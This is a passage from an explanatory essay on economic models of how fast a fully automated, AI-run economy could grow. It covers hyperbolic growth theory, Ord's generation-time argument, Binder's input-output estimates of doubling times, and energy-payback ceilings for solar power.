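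Each condition holds if the corresponding return to research is above one. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for new skills and 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, which accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty about the result. The model also leaves out researchers' need for computing power for training and experiments, which could slow progress even if both conditions hold.

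Automating research could cause a large temporary surge in growth even where the condition for hyperbolic growth fails. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. The world has roughly that many human researchers. The stock of chips has doubled about every ten months for six years.

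Some models limit how fast technology can improve. In one group, experiments have to run in sequence, so adding researchers eventually stops helping. In another, companies invest in research only because a new product earns a profit until a better one replaces it. If innovation became too fast, the profits would disappear before they covered the cost of the research. But these limits cap output growth only while production depends on people. If machines also do the production, output grows at s × A − δ, where s is the saving rate, A is the level of technology and δ is the depreciation rate. That growth rate keeps rising even when A improves slowly and steadily.

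### Three attempts to put numbers on it

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the more moderate conclusion that output grows exactly as fast as computing power in the long run. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls some work, such as producing energy or moving goods, a bottleneck because output cannot keep growing without more of it. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, and output then becomes proportional to total computing power plus a fixed amount for human labor.

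If computers also do the science, growth rises to

g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

where g_Y is the growth rate of output and g_Q is the growth rate of computing power. The extra term appears because computers now make goods and also find better ways of making them. Restrepo cites figures in which the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29% a year. If β is 3, which matches Bloom's estimate when researchers do not duplicate one another's work, output would grow by about 41% a year at that pace.

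Growth in Restrepo's model is explosive but steady, and he stresses that there is no singularity. Growth stays steady because he sets the growth of computing power in advance, rather than letting the model determine how much output is spent on building computers. If a constant share of output went into computers, each improvement in technology would let the economy build them faster, and growth would accelerate as it does in Trammell and Korinek's survey. Restrepo notes that a growth explosion would require an exploding amount of computing power. The disagreement is therefore about whether the supply of computers would respond to the size of the economy, and over several decades it is hard to see why it would not.

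The research group Epoch AI built a larger model, *GATE* (2025), to simulate the transition to full automation. In it, investment in AI increases computing power, which increases the share of tasks that AI can do. This automation raises output, which funds further investment. Tasks are complements, so those that AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating the others.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in their model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when the share is between 50% and 70%. They then added three more cautious assumptions: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and workers who lose their tasks cannot move to others. With all three, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive only around full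 automation.

The model does badly on quantities that people can already check. It puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners committed to their Stargate data centers. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the difference. The default simulation also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Because it is so far off on present spending, the model is a poor guide to the exact share of automation at which growth takes off. It is better evidence for the qualitative claim that growth could rise a great deal well before AI can do everything.

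Davidson gave his judgment as probabilities. In the main text of his 2021 report he puts the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. An appendix gives a central figure of about 30% and explains how he reached it:

- He gives a 45% chance that by 2080 there will be AI able to do any job that a skilled person can do remotely.
- If AI has that kind of economic impact, he sees an 80% chance that it tends to produce explosive growth, mostly because he trusts the models in which growth comes from ideas.
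- He allows a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck gets in the way.

The last two figures together give a 60% chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives. Davidson says he would have chosen about 75% if he had estimated this probability directly, and that on another day his overall figure might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%. The 25% is his weakest input because he had done very little research on bottlenecks.

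Davidson's estimate of 2080 for the arrival of such AI is the most outdated of his figures. Trammell and Korinek's 2025 revision cites a median forecast of 2033 for artificial general intelligence on the prediction site Metaculus. If the AI were certain to arrive in time, Davidson's other figures would imply a 60% chance of explosive growth.

### What an infinite prediction means

The economist Robert Solow objected in 1994 to models in which a quantity will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Since no real economy can be infinite, such a model must be wrong somewhere.

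Davidson replies that a theory can be accurate within limits and fail beyond them, just as Newton's mechanics works well only for objects that move much more slowly than light. An economy that already used its resources in the best possible way could also gain nothing more from research, so hyperbolic growth would stop. People who model AI research tend to agree that such models have limits. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes one well-known model whose creators take the infinite value to mark the point where the model breaks down.

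This supports the early part of the curve but doesn't show how long that part lasts. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines which features of a model produce the infinity and finds them more fragile than the economic models suggest. He writes about AI capability, but the mathematics applies to any quantity that feeds its own growth.

Let A be that quantity, and suppose that it grows at the rate dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA / f(A). Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

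t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, A becomes infinite at t*. If the integral is infinite, A never does, however fast it grows.

When f(A) is a power of A, as in the economic models, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Other formulas fall between the two. Ord's example is

dA/dt = A × log A

The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve. But A never becomes infinite, because the time it would take to do so, the integral of 1/(A log A), is infinite. The solution is a double exponential, A₀ raised to the power e^t. If A starts at 2.7 and the unit of time is a decade, A reaches about 500 million after 30 years and a 65-digit number after 50.

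Ord thinks growth could plausibly follow this formula if each researcher's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. He admits that few formulas lie between exponential growth and a singularity, and that small changes, such as ideas becoming harder to find, could easily push growth out of that range.

Ord's second argument is more general. The equations above assume that feedback is instantaneous, so a machine starts helping to produce other machines as soon as it exists. Real feedback takes time. For example, a company has to design a chip, build the factory, make the chips and put them to work before they can help design the next one. Ord calls the time needed to complete this loop once the "generation time".

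Suppose that the generation time is one year and that A grows by A² in each round. Starting from 2, it goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in four years. With instantaneous feedback, the same rule would take A from 2 to infinity in six months.

A fixed generation time rules out a singularity. Before any given date, the economy can complete only a finite number of rounds, and each round adds a finite amount, so A must be finite on that date. The argument works for any rule about how much each round adds, even if the generation time varies, as long as it never falls below some positive minimum.

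A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no singularity. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many rounds take two years in total, so A becomes infinite by then even if every round adds the same small amount.

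The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this possibility in 1985. Suppose computers take two years to double in speed, and then do all the research needed for further doublings. The next doubling would take one year, the one after it six months, and the whole infinite series, including the first two years, would take four years. In practice, some steps could not shrink like this. Ord notes that some loops take seconds, such as rewriting the software around an AI model, while others take decades, such as developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines. The fastest loops change only a small part of the process and would soon run out of improvements.

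Generation time is different from doubling time. In the example with yearly rounds, A grows 1,807-fold in the fourth year, so its doubling time has fallen to about a month, but a round still takes a year. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is accelerating, but not that it is heading for a singularity. Ord adds that growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% a month would be consistent with a curve that stays finite forever. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on the whole future course of the feedback, so measurements over a limited period cannot settle it.

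An infinite value does not always mean that something impossible has happened. For example, a perfectly reliable machine has an infinite average time between failures.

### Three limits and the curves they produce

Real growth would depart from a hyperbola well before the singularity, and what happened next would depend on the kind of limit it met. Ord distinguishes limits on a quantity's level, its absolute increase per year and its percentage growth.

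Without limits, an economy that now grows by 3% a year, and whose growth rate is proportional to its size, would be ten times as large after 30 years and infinite after 33 years and four months. In year 30, its growth rate would be 30%, and it would be adding three times today's output every year. The table shows what happens if one of three limits applies: output cannot exceed 100 times today's level, it cannot rise by more than three times today's output in a year, or it cannot grow at a continuous rate above 30% a year.

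| Year | No limit | Limit on level | Limit on yearly increase | Limit on percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 33 | 100 | 100 | 19 | 25 |
| 40 | none (infinite in year 33) | 100 | 40 | 201 |
| 50 | none | 100 | 70 | 4,034 |
| 60 | none | 100 | 100 | 81,000 |

With a ceiling on the level of output, the curve flattens into a horizontal line. In the table, growth stops abruptly, but it would probably slow as output neared the ceiling, making the curve S-shaped. A limit on the yearly increase gives a straight line that slopes upward forever. Its percentage growth keeps falling and is back to 3% by year 60. A limit on percentage growth gives an ordinary exponential curve, which soon rises far above the other two and has no upper bound of its own.

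All three curves match the hyperbola for the first 30 years, so no one could tell from those years' data which limit, if any, growth would later reach.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is an especially likely limit. If each round takes at least a certain time and improves A by a constant percentage, growth accelerates while the rounds get shorter, as in the hyperbolic models, then reaches a rate ceiling and continues as a fast exponential. Later it would slow down as A approached its highest possible level.

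### Where the ceiling has to come from

A minimum generation time rules out infinite output, but it does not cap the growth rate, as the example of A² shows. A rate ceiling also needs a limit on how much each round can add. If a round takes at least T years and multiplies output by at most m, annual growth cannot exceed

m^(1/T) − 1

If machines can increase output by 50% in six months, the maximum growth rate is 125% a year. If the same increase takes two years, the maximum is 22% a year. Growth theory does not determine the size of the increase or the time it takes, which depend on how long it takes to build and start up a factory and how much the factory then produces.

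Davidson points out that in the capital-only formula, if physical limits eventually stop technology from improving, output per unit of capital will reach some maximum, A_max, and growth will settle at s × A_max − δ. He expects that this growth could be very fast, but the model does not determine A_max. In Restrepo's model, the pace of growth depends on how quickly people can build computers, and he takes an eventual limit on computing power from other writers' estimates. Epoch AI also added to GATE separate constraints on energy and on the heat that computers give off.

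Growth models with full automation do not supply a ceiling of their own once machines can improve technology as well as copy themselves. Economists can use them to calculate a growth rate from facts about machines. The facts that matter most in these models are how much it costs to replace a worker, how much a machine produces in a year, how soon it wears out, and how long it takes to build the next one. People can measure most of these for today's machines, but the values for the best possible machines depend on physics.

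## How fast could a fully automated economy double with today's production methods?

US output could double in about a year if machines replaced every worker and no other technology improved, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online essays by Damon Binder, who works for the funder Coefficient Giving. Government statisticians already collect much of the data needed for this calculation: what each industry buys, how much equipment it uses and how quickly that equipment wears out.

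### Input-output tables and the Von Neumann growth rate

An input-output table lists what every industry buys from every other. The column for aluminum smelting, for example, gives the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminum. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure, as Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The latest detailed US tables cover 2017.

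If an economy neither trades nor consumes anything, everything it makes has one of three uses:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

In symbols,

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every industry's yearly output. The table A gives the inputs each industry uses up per dollar of output, B gives the capital it needs per dollar of yearly output, and D gives the capital it has to replace each year. The last term is gBx because an economy growing at rate g has to enlarge every industry's capital stock by the fraction g each year.

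Only one value of g satisfies the equation when every industry produces something. This is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy with given production methods can grow if it reinvests all its output. The solution also shows how large each industry has to be relative to the others.

Take an economy with only two industries, steel and machines:

- A dollar's worth of machines uses up 40 cents of steel, and a dollar's worth of steel uses up 20 cents of steel.
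- An industry needs $1 of machines for each dollar of machines it makes per year, and $2 of machines for each dollar of steel.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

If the economy makes $100 of machines a year, it needs $50 of steel, $40 for the machine makers and $10 for the steel mills themselves. The machine makers need $100 of machines and the steel mills another $100, so the capital stock is $200. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replaces worn-out ones and $80 adds to the stock. The economy grows by 80/200, or 40% a year, and doubles in 21 months.

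An economy can grow much faster if it uses its equipment more intensively. Suppose every plant runs twice as many hours. Half the machines can then do the same work, so the capital stock is only $100. If machines still wear out at 10% a year, replacing them takes $10, which leaves $90 for expansion, and growth is 90%.

Installation delays reduce growth more when growth is fast. If each new machine took six months to install, growth would fall from 40% to 32.5% in the first case and from 90% to 63% in the second, where the economy could otherwise have more than doubled in a year.

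### From free labor to a realistic rate

Binder's version has 398 industries and about 60 types of equipment and buildings. He added the public roads, water systems and power plants that private industry relies on. With free robots and AI, and plants running as they do now, the Von Neumann growth rate is 0.61 a year. This is about twice the 28% that the capital-only formula gave for an economy with capital worth three years of output. The rate is higher partly because an economy growing at its maximum rate builds no houses, shops or hospitals, which take a lot of capital and don't help to make more machines.

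He then made four corrections, at four levels of plant use. The table shows continuous annual growth rates, and each row includes the corrections above it.

| | Plants used as now | Full capacity within existing shifts | Round the clock, with realistic downtime | Every hour of the week, no downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free robots and computing | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at a cost | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
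| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. Robots could maintain machines faster than people do, but equipment would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. Before subtracting consumption, the growth rates in these columns are 0.59 and 0.95 a year, which give doubling times of about 14 and 9 months. With consumption, the doubling times are about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

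Data from other rich countries give a similar result on average. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 45 broader industries. He excluded Ireland, where multinationals' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look faulty. The remaining rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and averaged 0.54, the same as the US rate calculated with these broader industries. But these countries use similar production methods, so any error in the approach would probably affect them all. Binder found no reliable data for China, whose rate he expects to be somewhat higher because production there relies more on labor.

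### The cost of replacing a worker

Binder added two industries to the tables, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centers. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working around the clock, does the job of about four people. At $30 an hour, its work would cover its price in six weeks. Full-size humanoid robots now cost far more than $30,000, but Binder argues that they use much the same parts as cars and would become cheap in mass production. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized one for about $13,500.

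Every automated worker also needs computing power. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. On that basis, one server with eight AI chips could replace 130 workers. The server costs about $425,000 with its share of the data center, or about $3,300 per worker.

If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in 2.1 years with plants running as they do now, and in 1.5 years with plants running around the clock. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, so the increase could be larger than tenfold. Binder acknowledges that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth severely, though he expects computing costs to fall quickly. At that price, the computers needed to replace each worker would cost $3.3 million. Such an AI could not compete with people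 on cost, so it would not meet the definition of full automation.

### Ore, oil and electricity

As an economy grows, it has to mine poorer deposits. If the share of metal in an ore halves, miners have to dig up and crush twice as much rock for each ton of metal. Copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Since nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take roughly as much copper as people have mined in all of history.

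Binder estimated how much more capital mining would need per ton of metal if the economy grew and mining methods stayed the same:

| Metal | Economy 2 times today's size | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 times today's capital per ton | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (used in strong magnets) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Iridium (used in some equipment for making hydrogen) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

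These increases would hardly slow growth, because steel is the main metal in a fast-growing economy and iron is plentiful. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much capital, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Manufacturers could also replace copper with aluminum in most wiring, though the cables would have to be thicker.

The estimates cover only a short period of growth. An economy that doubles every 14 months is ten times larger in less than four years. Binder estimates that by then miners would be working copper ore with a grade of about 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are dispersed within ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder's rates are therefore best read as applying to the first few doublings. Later growth would depend on substitutes,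 recycling, new deposits such as those on the seabed, or better technology.

Oil would run short sooner. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second economy as large as today's would use 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, and that an economy five times today's size would need more oil than is left. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

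Binder therefore calculated how fast the economy could grow if it ran entirely on electricity from one source, at costs projected for 2030. Assuming plants run around the clock, and ignoring delays and consumption, the growth rate is 0.50 a year with nuclear power, 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, and 0.79 with fossil fuels. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

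His main table makes a much smaller adjustment for this. It doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel to account for both poorer ores and the move away from fossil fuels, and this lowers the rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. The headline figure of 0.59 is therefore too high for an economy that gave up fossil fuels, since its rate would be at or below 0.50 even before accounting for construction delays. Binder's later essay puts the doubling time of such an economy closer to two years than one.

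### Construction time and consumption

The main table assumes that new equipment waits an average of one month before it starts work and that new buildings wait six. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders install some of the materials near the end. Longer delays would not slow growth much. Even with an average wait of two years for buildings, the economy could double in about a year and a half, before allowing for costlier mining.

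Consumption has a larger effect. Binder uses the standard model of saving, and his results match an impatience rate of 10% a year and an η of 1.5, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With these values, people would reinvest 55% to 60% of the output left after replacing worn-out capital.

Growth is roughly proportional to the share of output that is reinvested. To grow by 30% a year, an economy with a maximum growth rate of 0.59 would have to reinvest about 44% of its output, and one with a maximum of 0.95 would have to reinvest about 28%. People in the United States now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out capital.

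Binder argues that people would save more if returns were this high, and that competition would push them to save even more. Suppose two countries start with equal output and each could grow at a rate of 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will have more than twice the other's output after two years. This is a good reason to expect high saving among rivals, but no country in history has faced such returns. Binder also says in the second part of the series that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving.

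### The shift to heavy industry

An economy can grow at the Von Neumann rate only once its industries are in the right proportions, and today's economy is far from that. Machinery accounts for 1.1% of US output but would account for 17% in the fastest-growing mix of industries. Construction would rise from 4.7% to 19.5%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. A country can't make this change at once, because building machine factories takes machines.

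The second part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the quickest path from today's US economy to one growing at the maximum rate, without letting consumption fall below its present level. It measures progress by utilities' output, since every industry uses energy and power plants are slow to expand.

| Assumptions | Years until utilities' output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
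|---|---|---|
| Plants used as now, consumption held at today's level, no delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| The same, with plants running around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Around the clock, at most 50% of output invested, half-year delays | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Around the clock, at most 30% invested, one-year delays | 6.7 | more than 10 |

If half of output is invested and delays last half a year, the economy grows by about 17% a year during its first doubling and about 35% a year during its second. A fully automated economy might therefore take several years to pass the 30% threshold for explosive growth, even without political obstacles.

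Saving more than about 70% of output would not help, because the factories that make capital goods could not expand any faster. Tearing down offices and shops for their materials would save a few months at most. The shift would be shorter if the economy had moved toward robots and factories before full automation arrived. It could take longer than the table shows, because the calculation assumes a single planner who knows which industries to expand and in what order.

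### A ceiling for fixed methods

If production methods stay the same, no way of arranging industries or directing investment can keep an economy growing faster than its Von Neumann rate. Better methods would raise this maximum, so if AI improves technology, Binder's figures are lower bounds on the maximum growth rate. Actual growth could still be much slower if people built few robots or consumed most of what the robots made.

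The upper bound on growth rises even without new inventions, because firms chose today's methods when labor was expensive. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates that existing and past methods would allow a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, at which the economy would double every four to eight months.

Binder starts from a rate of 0.68, which includes a separate construction delay for each industry but no allowance for poorer ores. Production without people would need no office buildings, payroll departments or driver's cabs, and removing these raises the rate to 0.88. He is more confident of this step than of the others. He then assumes that AI would bring average plants closer to the standard of the best ones, that firms would build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and that they would use more robots and less specialized machinery. Together, the four changes raise the rate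 to 1.28.

Fast growth favors cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life. The machine would do almost all its work when it was a negligible part of the economy, so it would be better to build a cheaper one that lasted a few years. But the more optimistic version of this estimate, which raises the combined rate to 1.41, relies on limits that the AI model Claude proposed for each type of equipment, and Binder says no measurements support them.

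Returning to older production methods could raise the growth rate further. The Von Neumann growth rate of the US economy, calculated as if labor were free, has more than halved since 1947. Over that time, manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per dollar of output. If robots could do the work of fifty people cheaply, an old steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery might be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and a lot of machinery.

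To estimate the gain, Binder used a computer program to choose among production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He could compare only 97 of the 398 industries across those years. Counting only goods he could compare in physical units, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, and excluding offices and other things that only people need, he gets a rate of 1.12. The rate rises to between 1.69 and 1.84 when he adds goods he could compare only by inflation-adjusted value, along with better management and cheaper equipment. The 1.12 figure is more reliable, because a dollar's worth of machinery in 1987 was not the same product as a dollar's worth in 2017.

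An engineer who commented on the third part had earlier made a cruder estimate that a machine shop that copies itself could double in about five weeks. His largest gain in speed came from making everything five times smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates that an automated economy with current physical technology would double about once a year, which is close to Binder's original figure.

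### Chip factories

In the discussion of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that advanced chips would hold back growth more than anything else, because chip factories are complex and their equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital the economy would need, and that building more factories in advance could make up for long delivery times. He added that the most advanced chips depend on a kind of lithography machine that might be hard to make in large numbers, but that production of older types would be much easier to expand.

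The reader was not convinced that more spending could overcome the delays, and thought that chips might become the bottleneck after several doublings even if they weren't at first. Binder conceded that he had not studied the question in detail and that a problem with chips could be hidden within a larger industry.

Binder's method makes this more likely, because it takes the capital needed per dollar of output from about 70 broader industries, even though the detailed tables list chipmaking separately. Chip factories are among the most expensive plants anyone builds, but he assigns them the same capital per dollar of output as the average maker of computers and electronics. The test with tenfold costs gives some reassurance because it covers a large rise in the price of computing, but it does not cover a shortage of specialized machines that stops chip production from growing for a few years.

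### Who would want the output?

Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since people don't need a new car every other day. A commenter replied that automated factories could keep expanding whether or not ordinary consumers wanted their products, for example because countries might compete in arms races or leaders might try to remake the world to fit an ideology. The reader answered that these were special cases, not normal economic growth.

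Binder argues in a later essay that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting any goods that are too expensive to make now. That is enough to justify the first three or four doublings, but growth at that speed for decades would require new wants, military rivalry or owners who keep investing for its own sake.

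He measures growth in physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much. Doubling the output of steel, power and machinery might raise gross world product (GWP) by much less than 100% if those goods became very cheap.

### Possible, but how likely?

Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on an online forum. He thinks the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This fairly describes what an input-output calculation can do. Binder assumes full automation at the start and works out what the machines could produce. The tables don't show when AI capable of full automation will arrive or whether governments will allow its use.

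Binder gives other reasons to think this is likely. A country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them, so he thinks some country would eventually allow them. The economists Jones and Tonetti expect tasks that improve slowly to hold back the rest of the economy, but Binder notes that if people still had to do one task in 20, moving all workers to that task would let output grow 20-fold before labor ran short.

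He goes further in the first part of the series, where he writes that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. His own results on consumption show that this claim is too strong. With a maximum growth rate of 0.59 a year, a fully automated economy that reinvested only a tenth of its output would grow by about 6% a year and take almost 12 years to double.

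## How fast could it double with the best technology that physics allows?

A fully automated economy would soon replace today's methods. Binder expects AI systems to vastly outnumber human minds within a few doublings, and their inventions to transform production again. Better methods raise the Von Neumann growth rate, so an upper bound that covers future technology has to rest on a constraint that no invention can remove. Binder has worked out one such constraint in detail, which is that building an energy supply takes energy.

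### Energy payback time as a rate ceiling

Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy that went into building it. Suppose a solar farm supplies power P and has a payback time of τ years. Building it took P × τ of energy. If its owners put all its output into building more solar farms, they add P/τ of new capacity per year, so

growth rate = 1/τ

doubling time = 0.69 × τ

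Solar panels now take about a year, depending on location, to generate as much energy as was used to make them, according to the *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German research institute. If all their output went into making more panels, capacity could double in 8.3 months. Doubling takes less than a year because the new panels start producing energy before the old ones have generated as much as was used to make them. An economy that ran only on these panels could not keep growing faster than this, even if energy were the only limit on its growth.

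The argument applies to any sector that has to reproduce itself. Steel mills, for example, contain steel, and so do the trucks and machines that supply them. A sector's payback time, τ, is the time it needs to make enough of its own product to build a copy of itself, including what its suppliers use. The whole economy can grow no faster than 1/τ for that sector.

The economy's actual maximum is lower than any of these ceilings, because each one leaves out the other products that the economy has to make. In the earlier example of an economy with only steel and machines, each industry's payback time of 1.25 years would allow growth of 80% a year, but the two together can grow at only 40%.

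In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates payback times for US industries. He assumes that robots and computers have replaced workers, plants run at emergency capacity, and firms have removed equipment that only people need.

| Sector | Payback time with today's energy sources | Payback time if solar panels power everything |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
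| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With today's mix of energy sources, the whole economy can grow at most at a rate of 1.15 a year, far below what any single sector would allow. With solar power the maximum is 0.48, and electricity alone caps it at 0.64. The solar figure assumes a longer energy payback time than the usual one year, partly because many published figures count the fuel a power plant would have burned to make the same electricity, while an all-electric economy can use only the electricity itself.

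Real energy systems also wear out, take time to build and have other customers. Kessides and Wade (2010), in *Towards a Sustainable Global Energy Supply Infrastructure*, include all three. Their result is equivalent to

(g + 1/T) × (1 + g × d) = s/τ

where g is the growth rate, T is the lifetime of a plant, d is the average construction time and s is the share of net energy that goes into new plants. On data from before 2002, solar power had a payback time of 4.76 years. If all its output had gone into new panels, capacity would have taken almost five years to double. With a fifth of its output, it would have taken 83 years, because panels would have worn out nearly as fast as new ones arrived. With a payback time of one year, a lifetime of 20 years and half a year of construction, the same formula gives doubling times of one year and five years.

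An energy industry can grow faster than its own output allows only by drawing on energy from elsewhere. *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth* (Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi, 2010) identifies a critical growth rate at which a growing set of power plants yields no net energy. The solar industry exceeded that rate for about a decade, since a Stanford study found that it used more energy than it produced from 2000 until about 2012 (Golden, 2013, *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer*). Around 2008 it used 75% more, so it was growing at roughly 1.75 times the rate that its own output could have supported. Most of the energy for making panels came from fossil fuels, an outside supply that an economy running entirely on solar power would not have.

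Payback times have fallen mainly because manufacturers use less material and energy for each panel. Silicon cells needed about 16 grams of silicon per watt of capacity in 2004 and about 2 grams in 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE. The physical ceiling depends on how much further material and energy use per panel can fall.

### The least energy that materials need

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to turn raw materials into finished ones. Turning iron ore into iron, for example, requires separating oxygen atoms from iron atoms, and no process can do this with less energy than the difference in Gibbs free energy between the starting materials and the products. The table compares this minimum with what industry uses now, using Binder's figures. A megajoule is about 0.28 kilowatt-hours.

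| Material | Energy used today (megajoules per kg) | Thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 7 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Silicon for power electronics | 66 | 8 |
| Aluminum | 76 | 29 |

The minimum for copper is negative because its ores contain sulfur, which releases more energy when it reacts with oxygen than it takes to free the metal. Copper is still expensive to produce, since miners have to crush about 200 tons of rock for each ton of metal.

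Better processes would save only a limited amount of energy. The best iron and aluminum plants already use no more than about twice the minimum, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Getting closer usually takes more elaborate equipment, which also takes energy to build. Using less material could save much more, because the thickness of a solar panel could vary far more than the energy needed per kilogram does.

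### A solar farm that lasts one year

Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to help them survive decades outdoors. Since fast growth favors cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, Binder, with help from Claude, designed a system that would last only a year.

His panel is a plastic film that machines would unroll on the ground and staple down, much as farmers lay plastic mulch. It contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light well enough to work at half a thousandth of a millimeter thick. A square meter weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it would supply 40 watts, averaged over day and night, so it would take just over a day to recover the energy used to make the panel alone.

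The rest of the system takes longer to return the energy used to build it. A battery holds energy in chemical bonds, and bonds of similar strength determine how much energy it takes to make the battery's materials, so a battery usually takes several times more energy to build than it can hold. The only way around this is to store energy in a material that needs almost no processing, and Binder chose iron ore. His batteries turn the ore into iron when they charge and let the iron rust when they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, and nobody has run the catalyst they need for more than a few hundred hours, let alone a year.

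Over long distances, transmission takes more energy to build than any other part of the system. At 1,000 km, cables, towers and other electrical equipment account for almost two-thirds of the energy needed to build a system with storage. The table shows energy payback times in days, first using the energy that industry now needs to make each material and then using the thermodynamic minimum.

| Distance to users | No storage, today's energy use | No storage, minimum | With storage, today's energy use | With storage, minimum |
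|---|---|---|---|---|
| On site | 1.7 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 km | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43 | 15 | 28 | 10 |

Storage shortens the payback time at distances of 1,000 km or more. Without storage, a power line has to carry the whole day's energy during daylight, with a peak at noon, so it needs about 2.5 times as much metal as a line that carries the same energy at a steady rate.

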